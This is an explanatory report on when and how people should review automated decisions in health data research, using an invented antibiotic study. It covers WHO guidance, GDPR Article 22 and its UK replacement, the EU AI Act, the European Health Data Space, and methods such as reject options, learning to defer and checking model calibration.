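"Full control" is the strongest wording in any of these reports. Taken literally, it leaves little room for a program that acts by itself. But WHO applied it to health care and medical decisions, and merging two records for a study isn't a medical decision. The practical suggestions are also milder than the principle. An organisation can decide whether to use AI for a particular decision and how much discretion its staff have. Developers can build systems that rank several options instead of offering one. A clinician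 should be able to override the system.

Ranking gives the clinician alternatives to compare. If a program recommends only antibiotic B, a pharmacist who disagrees has to come up with an alternative herself. If it lists three drugs with each one's estimated kidney risk, she can see that the second is almost as safe as the first and suits a patient who is allergic to the first. However, she might also choose the top drug without considering the others.

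The ITU edition also describes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during development and after it goes into use. Professionals, patients and designers discuss which points are critical and place human supervision there. A revision of France's bioethics law includes a version of this warranty.

Patients may well know where a program is likely to go wrong. Someone who has been on dialysis could tell the antibiotic team that clinics often ask about relatives' kidneys when looking for a donor, so notes often mention a father or sister on dialysis. The team could then have a nurse read every note that mentions both dialysis and a relative.

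WHO later issued guidance on large multimodal models, which can accept several types of data, such as text and images, and produce several types of output. The guidance first appeared in January 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's article *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024), and WHO now lists it under March 2025. It includes recommendations for governments, which have the main responsibility for setting standards.

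CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reported that the guidance lists automation bias among professionals and patients as a risk. This complicates the 2021 principle, because a clinician's power to override a system doesn't protect patients if the clinician doesn't notice that the system is wrong. When a patient at home asks a chatbot about her antibiotics, there may be no clinician involved.

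#### Oversight of evidence for policy

Health data projects also produce evidence for governments. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a discussion paper announced in June 2026, covers this use. Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to restrict antibiotic A and asks a language model to summarise 60 studies of it. The paper would have officials treat the summary as a provisional input. People remain responsible for framing the question, judging the quality of the studies, interpreting them in the local context and weighing the ethical considerations.

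WHO recommends building in "human-in-the-loop decision gateways" from the beginning. In the ministry, a gateway could require a kidney specialist and a statistician to check the summary against the main studies before any recommendation reaches the minister. WHO also recommends reviewing where the data came from, testing for bias and auditing systems after deployment. For "living" evidence reviews, which are updated as new studies appear, WHO suggests combining automated searches with structured human verification and continuing to pay for reviewers' training.

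The training also matters because, according to WHO, policy-makers who rely too much on automated systems may lose their capacity for critical analysis, and with it the ability to challenge the systems' output. An official who has approved 40 summaries without opening a study, for example, may struggle to find the mistake in the next one. WHO cites no measurements of this effect, so it is hard to know how fast it happens. If it does happen, adding more gateways won't fix it, because the person at each one will be less and less able to check the output.

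### Review when the affected person asks for it

The discussion paper also describes how the Dutch government used an algorithm to assess childcare benefits, which led to racial profiling and unjust accusations against thousands of families. Better checks beforehand might have prevented some of the accusations, but families who had already been accused needed someone who could withdraw the accusation.

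In *Digital Futures in Mind*, Gooding, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone subject to an automated decision that draws on data about their mental health should be able to request and receive a human review. They base this on a principle from the EU expert group that people interacting with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Most of the authors have first-hand experience of mental health services, distress or disability.

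The review takes place after the decision, but Gooding and colleagues don't mean this as approval of the systems in question. They think some may need to be changed or stopped before they do harm. They expect the strength of the review to vary with the technology and the setting. They cite a strong version from a European charter on AI in the courts, under which a competent court must hear a case if someone requests a review.

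A good reason to let people ask for review is that they often know things about themselves that nobody else would check. For example, a program might read "denies hearing voices" in a woman's notes and record a psychotic illness. A data manager looking through a list of diagnoses would see nothing odd, but the woman would spot the error as soon as she saw her record.

Huq found that confident and educated people may be more likely to use individual appeals, and review on request has the same weakness. Someone in a mental health crisis would find it hard to fill in a form. Review also comes too late for some decisions. If a program wrongly flags a message as a suicide threat, police may already have gone to the person's home before a reviewer can correct the record and perhaps prevent a second visit.

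Review on request also offers little protection in a research dataset, because the woman doesn't know the label exists, so the research team would have to find the error without her.

### What the reports agree on and what they leave open

The table compares the main recommendations.

| Report | What triggers review | When it happens | Who does it | What power they have | What the project records |
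|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Statistical Society and Institute and Faculty of Actuaries | The team delegates decisions to a system | At review points that the team sets | People with agreed responsibility for the model | Approve, update or retire the model | Operating constraints; when, how and why the team delegated decisions |
| UK government, 2020 | The team's own assessment, especially a score of 3 or less | Throughout the project | The team, with senior or outside experts | Challenge the project or end it | Answers, scores and the reasons for low scores |
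| UK government, 2025 | A decision could significantly affect people, or someone contests it | Before the final decision, and again after a challenge | Named overseers and a human decision-maker | Make the final decision; intervene | How much runs automatically; who is responsible; important decisions |
| Data Ethics Commission | The system's potential for harm | Before use, after it or continuously, depending on the level | Mainly regulators | Inspect or license the system | Datasets, models and runs of software that may cause lasting harm |
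| WHO's 2021 principles, ITU edition | Use of AI in health care, with more oversight for higher risks | During development and use | Clinicians, patients and designers | Override an output; decide whether to use the system | How the institution chose the system, its uses and its known limits |
| WHO, 2026 | AI output feeds into health policy | At gateways before a decision, and in audits after deployment | Teams from several disciplines | Reject or correct findings; change or retire the tool | Assumptions, sources and reasons |
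| Gooding and colleagues | The affected person asks | After the decision | A human reviewer | Depends on the technology and setting | Left open |

The reports agree most clearly that using a program doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility. The Royal Statistical Society and Institute and Faculty of Actuaries hold the individual practitioner responsible, while the UK government holds the public body responsible for every decision that an algorithm assists. These positions are compatible, but a hospital and its analyst can each end up waiting for the other to act, which is a good reason to name the people responsible, as the government now recommends.

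Data ethics reports also widely agree that riskier systems need more oversight, but it is harder to decide whose risk counts. Under the UK government's test, a team would look for decisions that significantly affect individuals or groups. Most steps in the antibiotic study would seem harmless under this test, because no single match or label has much effect on anyone. Germany's Data Ethics Commission would also consider the number of people affected and the harm to society. The same steps then look more serious, since thousands of small errors in one direction could produce a wrong finding about a common drug. The German test therefore seems better for research.

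The reports differ most over what a person should review, with some concentrating on the model and others on individual decisions. Suppose the linkage program has a named owner who reviews it every six months. The review may reveal that the program keeps missing matches for women who changed their surnames, but it won't help a patient who finds a stranger's kidney disease recorded in her notes today. A hospital complaints desk can help her within a week, but it will probably never hear from the women whose matches were missed, because nothing in their records looks wrong to them. A project whose data may return to patient care needs both kinds of review, and no report on this list explains how to divide a limited budget between them.

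Data ethics reports also give little guidance on resolving disagreements. If an investigator wants to keep a patient in the cohort and the data manager wants to remove her, a requirement for "human oversight" doesn't specify which of them decides. The investigator knows more medicine but also wants the study to reach its target number of patients. Before the project starts, the team should decide who has the final say and what to do when a reviewer overrides the program far more often than her colleagues do.

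General guidance passes over some questions that research raises, such as what to tell participants about automated steps. WHO addressed research ethics separately in July 2026. Words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" also don't help a team judge how well its reviewers perform, though the European Data Protection Supervisor took up the conditions for effective review in 2025. A clerk may have the time, training and authority that these reports recommend and still miss half the false matches. To check, the team could put 50 pairs that it knows to be false into the clerk's normal queue and count how many the clerk rejects.

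## When does the law require a person to be involved?

Ethics reports recommend human oversight for most uses of a program that could affect people. The law requires it less often, and not for most steps in a health data study. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers some of the decisions that programs make about people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind it to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

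### Article 22 step by step

Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, applies only if three conditions are met. The first is that there is a decision, a word the GDPR doesn't define but judges read broadly. If a hospital's software uses the kidney model from the invented antibiotic study to choose who gets daily blood tests, it makes a decision about each patient.

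The second condition is that the decision is "based solely on automated processing". A hospital's decision still meets this condition if someone just clicks "approve" on every output. As Rijo notes, European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

The third is that the decision has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Neither is medical, but a patient who misses the test that would have caught her kidney damage is surely affected as much as someone who is refused credit.

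A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Even when an exception applies, a program may use health data for such a decision only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. The GDPR also lets hospitals use health data to provide care and researchers use them for science, but neither ground is enough for these decisions. A hospital that lawfully reads a woman's record to treat her therefore can't rely on the same ground to let a program alone refuse her daily tests.

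When a program decides under the contract or consent exception, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A hospital can therefore comply in two ways. It can give a pharmacist a real say in each decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or it can let the program decide under an exception and have someone reconsider the result if the patient asks. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, calls the pharmacist's role "human involvement" and the later reconsideration "human intervention".

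A patient who contests a decision also needs to know how the program reached it. According to Rijo, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must take its claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. With a proper explanation, the woman taking ibuprofen might learn that the kidney model considers only prescribed drugs, which would give her something specific to challenge.

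### When a score counts as the decision

Many health models produce a score that someone else uses to decide what to do next. The leading case on this arrangement is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

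The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused credit to consumers with low scores.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation of the automated decision from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA officially wouldn't have made a decision. The bank couldn't give her one either, since it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

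The Court also held that Article 22, although worded as a right, is in principle a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. It held too that a national law that authorises automated decisions must give people at least the same rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision as the contract and consent exceptions do.

Suppose the university runs the kidney model and sends scores to the four hospitals, where wards refuse daily tests to nearly everyone with a low score. Under the Court's reasoning, the university may be making automated decisions about the hospitals' patients. The ruling concerned credit, so a court would still have to decide whether it extends to medicine. But the gap in protection would be the same, because the hospital couldn't explain the score and the university would deny having decided anything.

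It is harder to say how much independent judgment a hospital needs to show. As with the clerk who confirms matched records, the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a pharmacist is using her judgment or just clicking to accept. The Court accepted the German court's finding about the banks and didn't need to distinguish between the two. A hospital would be wise to keep better evidence than the rate, such as notes of which facts the pharmacist checked and why she changed a result.

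### Has the EU amended Article 22?

As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of when automated decisions are allowed. It would also let organisations use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

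EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and it had none when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported the agreement four days later.

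The name "Digital Omnibus" causes some confusion because a separate part of the package, which amends the AI Act, has already become law. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from June, shows the two parts on different timetables. A report that "the Omnibus is in force" therefore doesn't mean that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions have changed.

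### The UK's new test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026, the date set by *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, still officially called *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

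For most kinds of data, a program may now make significant decisions alone if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

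That description doesn't fit health data well. A program still can't make a significant decision based even partly on health data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind it. The only other exception is when a contract or law makes the decision necessary or permits it, and there is also a substantial public interest. A British hospital that wants software alone to allocate kidney tests is therefore in much the same position as a German one.

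#### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The UK GDPR doesn't define "meaningful", so organisations look to the regulator. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a draft updated in March, says the reviewer needs the authority and discretion to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision while the decision can still be changed. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular patient.

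The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. According to the ICO, spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If a pharmacist reviews a random 5% of low-risk ratings, she may learn a good deal about the model, but software alone has decided for the other 95% of patients. Sampling is a sensible way to check record linkage in a study, but it doesn't exempt decisions about patients' care from the rules.

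The ICO also does not count some automatic steps as decisions. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, a person made the decision and the till only applied it. By this reasoning, a rule that blocks any table with a count below ten is a human decision. A model that scores people by their past behaviour makes its own decisions, because it evaluates those people.

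The ICO's guidance on this is not yet final. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the older guidance will stay available until the ICO has finished consulting. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) reports that the ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

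Organisations don't seem to agree on what meaningful involvement requires. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that they apply it inconsistently. Critics also doubt that the law should rely so heavily on human reviewers.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about people, whatever kind of software makes them, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concerns the design of high-risk AI systems. A simple database search can fall under Article 22 but not Article 14, because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

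Companies that develop high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Depending on the risk and setting, the people assigned to this task should be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
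- stop the system safely

Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital can therefore break the law by assigning oversight to a trainee who isn't allowed to use the override button, even if the developer supplied one that works.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A hospital could comply by having someone watch the system and step in when necessary. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

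A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes triage of emergency patients and decisions on eligibility for public health services. Or the system may be, or be part of, a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws. Many medical devices need this assessment, including much of the software that helps doctors choose a treatment.

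Developers and hospitals have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Until then, Article 14 is a useful design guide but is not legally binding.

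#### The research exemptions

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If the antibiotic team trains its own program to find kidney disease in notes and uses it only for research, the program is exempt.

A general language model bought from a company isn't exempt in the same way, because the company didn't make it solely for research. Article 14 still rarely applies, since extracting facts for a study isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The company must still meet any other duties it has under the Act.

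A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The team can test the kidney model on five years of old records under this exemption, but needs to check the law again before trying it on a ward.

### Decisions drawn from secondary use

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, will give researchers a common way to obtain health records for secondary use. They will apply to a public health data access body in each country and receive a permit if successful. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029.

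Article 54 of the regulation prohibits permit holders from using the data to make decisions that harm a person or group. The ban covers decisions that have legal, social or economic effects, or that affect people in a similarly significant way. The article also prohibits using the data to offer people worse terms for insurance or credit.

Unlike Article 22, Article 54's prohibition applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, and it protects groups as well as individuals. Suppose an insurer obtains the records, finds that people who took antibiotic A have more kidney disease, and raises their premiums. Article 22 wouldn't prevent this if an employee made a real decision about each customer, but Article 54 would.

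### Three cases

The table shows how these rules work together in three versions of the antibiotic project. In the European Health Data Space column, we assume that the 2029 rules already apply and that the team obtained its records with a permit.

| Case | GDPR Article 22 and its UK replacement | AI Act, Article 14 | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study publishes only totals | Don't apply | Doesn't apply | Results must be anonymous, and nobody may use the records against patients |
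| The study sends risk scores to doctors | Apply if the scores in practice decide patients' care | Will apply if the system is high-risk and no research exemption covers it | The team may not re-identify patients to send scores |
| A program refuses a data request | May apply if it evaluates the researcher and the refusal has serious effects | Doesn't apply | The access body must justify a refusal |

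#### A study that publishes only totals

The team publishes its finding that 3.1% of patients on antibiotic A and 2.4% on antibiotic B lost kidney function. To produce these figures, its programs made millions of choices about which records to match, include or exclude. Being left out of a study doesn't normally change anyone's rights or treatment, so none of these choices meets the third condition of Article 22.

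Recital 162, one of the GDPR's introductory paragraphs, describes processing for statistical purposes as producing aggregate data that nobody uses to support decisions about a particular person. Much health data research fits this description, so it falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Researchers still need a lawful basis for using the records and must keep them secure, and a research ethics committee may ask for human checks that no statute requires.

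The law therefore has a large gap in research. A wrong finding about antibiotic A could harm thousands of future patients, but Article 22 would not protect them because no program made a decision about them. There is no equivalent protection for people harmed by an incorrect study.

#### A study that returns risk scores to doctors

The team now sends each patient's kidney risk score to their ward. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a hospital system that predicts how urgently incoming patients need care and triages them accordingly. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no one is meaningfully involved. It also lists access to medical treatment among the effects that can make a decision significant.

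Whether Article 22 or its UK replacement applies depends on what happens on the ward. If the pharmacist considers the score, asks the woman about her other medicines and can order the tests anyway, a person has made the decision. If software orders tests for everyone above the cut-off and nobody reviews the other patients, the article or its replacement applies, and the hospital needs explicit consent or a law that allows this use of health data.

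Consent to take part in the study doesn't necessarily cover automated decisions. A patient may have agreed to let researchers analyse her records without agreeing to let a program decide whether she gets a blood test. The team should ask for that consent separately, and a patient who says no still needs a person to decide about her tests.

The AI Act's exemption for research done solely for science becomes harder to rely on once scores influence care. The exemption for earlier testing doesn't cover trials in real-world conditions. If the kidney model is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, Article 14 will apply to it from August 2028. If it triages emergency patients, Article 14 will apply from December 2027. Rules on medical devices and clinical studies apply in the meantime.

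The European Health Data Space regulation forbids permit holders from re-identifying people, so with a permit the team couldn't look up the patients and send their scores to the wards. If researchers make a significant finding about someone's health, they must tell the access body, which informs the hospital or other organisation that supplied the record. National law governs how the patient or her doctor finds out. A hospital that wants routine scores would do better to run the finished model on its own records as part of care, and take on the duties that involves.

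#### A program that refuses a researcher's data request

Suppose a program rejects a researcher's application for hospital records. The decision is about her, not the patients, so the special rule on health data usually doesn't apply. Her application does contain personal data, such as her name, employer and qualifications. But if the university was the applicant, there may be no decision about an individual, and the GDPR doesn't protect organisations.

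Whether the law requires a person to be involved can depend on how a program reaches its result. Suppose a dataset's terms exclude commercial research and the program rejects every application with the "commercial" box ticked. On the ICO's reasoning, the people who wrote the terms made that decision. If the program scores researchers on their publications and past conduct, it is evaluating them. The ICO's distinction comes from draft British guidance, so a European court might treat even the first program as making a decision.

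The effect on the researcher also varies. A rejection may delay a large group with three other datasets by a week, but a doctoral student may lose the project her degree depends on. The ICO suggests considering effects on employment and education, and advises organisations that can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. For a data access committee, that would mean letting any rejected applicant ask a member to review the decision. This precaution takes little work, since few applicants are likely to need it.

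If the refusal counts as significant, UK and EU law now differ. In the UK, the committee can let the program decide as long as the committee offers the four safeguards. In the EU, it needs one of the exceptions. It would struggle to show that an automatic refusal was necessary for a contract, because its members could have read the application themselves.

A wrong approval could do more damage than a wrong refusal, because it might give thousands of patients' records to someone who shouldn't have them. Article 22 probably doesn't require a person to check approvals, since approving a request isn't a decision about any particular patient. Under the rest of the GDPR, the committee would still have to share the records lawfully and keep them secure.

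## How can a project decide which outputs to review and when to override them?

The team in the hypothetical antibiotic study can legally choose how to check most of what its programs do. It can't check everything, because the hospitals supply two million notes and its nurses might manage to review a few thousand. The team needs a way to decide which outputs a person should review and what counts as a good reason to change one.

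### Sorting decisions by the harm a mistake could do

For each kind of decision, the team can start by asking how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether the team could undo it, how many people one fault could affect, and whether those people would find out and could contest the result.

Canadian federal departments answer similar questions before they let a program make or assist decisions about people. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the effects of a Level I decision are usually brief and reversible, while those of a Level IV decision are often permanent. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Before then, a program could decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Human involvement still increases with the level.

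Departments determine their risk level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points. Questions about the decision and its impact, including harm to health and reversibility, carry only 60 of those points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and perfect answers elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II. Real systems will rarely have perfect answers elsewhere, but because the tool adds up points, good data security can offset an irreversible harm in the score. Staff who don't know an answer are also instructed to pick the option with the lowest score, so a department can get a lower risk level if it doesn't look for the answer.

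If a mistake would be both serious and irreversible, a health data team should have a person examine every case.

Kandikatla and Radeljić also ask whether someone would detect the error before it did harm. For example, a plausible list of the wrong 3,000 patients could go unnoticed even through publication in a journal.

| Decision in the antibiotic study | Harm from one mistake | Can the team undo it? | People one fault could affect | Can they contest it? | Suitable review |
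|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling notes or merging records for the study only | Very small | Yes, until publication | Thousands, if errors lean one way | No, they don't know about it | Uncertain cases and a random sample |
| Copying merged records back into hospital notes | Wrong treatment | Only once someone notices | Everyone with a false match | Yes, if they see their records | Every merge that adds a serious diagnosis, and others on request |
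| Refusing a patient daily kidney tests | Missed kidney damage | Not after the damage | Everyone the model rates too low | Yes, if the ward tells them | Every refusal, and again on request |
| Releasing a table of results | Someone identifies a patient | No | A few patients in each table | Too late to help | Every table |

Most projects will need a mixture of reviews, because each kind has a different weakness. Reviewing everything takes the most time and tires the reviewers. Reviewing uncertain cases works only if the team can tell which cases are uncertain. Reviewing a random sample shows how often the program is wrong but leaves nearly all the errors uncorrected. Review on request helps only people who know there is something to ask about.

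### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a program has labeled a note and a nurse could check the label. Let *p* be the chance that the label is wrong, *d* the chance that the nurse corrects a wrong label, and *w* the chance that she changes a correct label to a wrong one. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong label and *c* the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. A review removes *pdL* of this on average, but adds (1 − *p*)*wL* because the nurse sometimes changes a correct label. It is worth doing if the difference is greater than its cost:

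*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*wL* > *c*

Solving for *p* gives a threshold:

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *w*) / (*d* + *w*)

The team can set *L* without estimating it in money by asking how many notes it would have a nurse read to prevent one wrong label. If the answer is 20, then *L* = 20*c*. Suppose also that the nurse changes 2% of correct labels to wrong ones, so *w* = 0.02. If she corrects 80% of wrong labels, the threshold is 0.07/0.82, or about 0.085, and she should read every note whose label has more than an 8.5% chance of being wrong. If she corrects only half, the threshold rises to 0.07/0.52, or about 0.135.

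The table gives the average gain from one review after subtracting its cost.

| Chance that the label is wrong | Nurse corrects 80% of errors | Nurse corrects 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.58*c* | −0.88*c* |
| 10% | +0.24*c* | −0.36*c* |
| 20% | +1.88*c* | +0.68*c* |
| 40% | +5.16*c* | +2.76*c* |

The weaker nurse should see fewer notes because she corrects fewer wrong labels, while her time costs just as much and she wrongly changes just as many correct ones. Only the notes most likely to be mislabeled are worth her time. A team with one nurse of each kind should send notes with an 8.5% to 13.5% chance of being mislabeled to the stronger nurse. If a nurse corrected only 5% of errors, the threshold would reach 100% and she should review nothing.

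These numbers are invented. A real team has to measure *d* and *w* for its own reviewers, for example by mixing notes with known answers into their normal work. If more notes pass the threshold than the nurses can read, the nurses should start with the notes whose outputs are most likely to be wrong.

The formula uses the same loss for a missed error as for a spoiled output, which is sometimes badly wrong. Blocking a safe table delays the researchers by a day, but a released table that identifies a patient can't be recalled. Ignoring the delay shortens the rule to *pdL* > *c*. If the loss from a disclosure is 1,000 times the effort of a check and the checker catches 80% of unsafe tables, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about one table in 800 is unsafe. So it can make sense to check every table but only a small share of the notes.

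### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s. A program with a "reject option" gives no answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of this work to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a program keeps its most probable answer only if the probability is high enough, and otherwise passes the case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for yes-or-no questions. If passing a case on is considered a fifth as bad as an error, the program answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80% and no when it is below 20%, and passes on the cases in between.

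If the reviewer is perfect (*d* = 1 and *w* = 0), the review formula becomes Chow's rule, and the threshold is *c*/*L*, or 5% in the nurse example. A team that applied Chow's rule to the weaker nurse would have her read every note between 5% and 13.5%, and each of those reviews would produce a net loss on average.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous case fits more than one answer, such as a note that reads "possible kidney disease, repeat bloods". A novel case is unlike the data the model learned from, such as a note from a fifth hospital with its own abbreviations. A nurse who has worked there may read the hospital's notes easily. The ambiguous note is probably just as ambiguous to her, so the team should also give her the blood results or record the answer as unknown.

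Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction to separate ambiguous cases from novel ones. The program compares a new case with earlier ones and lists every answer that would not make the case look too unusual. If both yes and no are on the list, the case is ambiguous, and if the list is empty, the case is novel. The program keeps its answer only when the list has exactly one. The researchers prove how often these single answers will be wrong, provided that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, which would not be true at the fifth hospital.

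#### Taking the reviewer's skill into account

Chow's rule does not account for who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which developers train a system on the reviewer's past decisions as well as on the right answers. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, it may be better to use the model's uncertain answer than to pass the case on. Madras and colleagues used simulated reviewers because they had trouble obtaining real decisions.

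*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to existing systems that read medical images, without retraining them. Its program, CoDoC, learns from past cases that include the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, and defers to the clinician if the clinician is. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores because cut-offs fitted to a small number of cancers may not work on new patients.

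Researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, screened between 2012 and 2015. Compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, it gave 25% fewer false positives, found as many cancers and cut clinicians' work by 66%. But the clinicians had made their readings years earlier, during routine work. They might read differently if they knew a program was sending them only the difficult cases.

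For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no way of deferring by confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A team therefore can't assume that deferral will help just because its model produces a confidence score.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, also found no benefit from standard deferral on 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings. The AI model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and the deferral system 92.0%. They then added a third option, sending a case to a radiologist together with the AI model's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38.2% of cases.

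The best version used only the disease each question was about, and adding the image didn't improve it. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one imaginary reader, so a hospital might not see such a large gain. Still, sorting by type of question is appealing for a health data team because it is simple and doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

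### When the model's confidence is wrong

Teams often take *p* from the model's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Suppose the note-reading program gives 1,000 labels a 5% chance of being wrong, but 15% are wrong. The stronger nurse would skip them all, because 5% is below her threshold. If she read them, she would correct about 120 errors and make about 17 correct labels wrong.

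The probabilities don't have to be exact, because Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out. But errors that push cases across the threshold do matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed different thresholds for different answers. For instance, if the program is overconfident about "no kidney disease" labels, the antibiotic team could send more of them to a nurse.

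Language models can state their confidence as a number, but that number may be a poor guide to their accuracy. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions each. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for questions about skin but 14 for social and preventive medicine. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but a team choosing a model still has to check calibration separately from accuracy, and for each kind of question.

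In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models' certainty scores had almost no correlation with their accuracy. One model, Grok, gave 69.2% of its answers the maximum score of 10. A team couldn't use these scores to choose cases for review, because most would be tied. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found a similar problem in literature reviews, where models that caught nearly all the relevant studies were often among the worst calibrated.

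Letting a model leave difficult questions unanswered isn't enough to catch its errors. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a language model filled in a clinical registry from patients' records. It left 1% of 4,214 questions unanswered and got 9% wrong.

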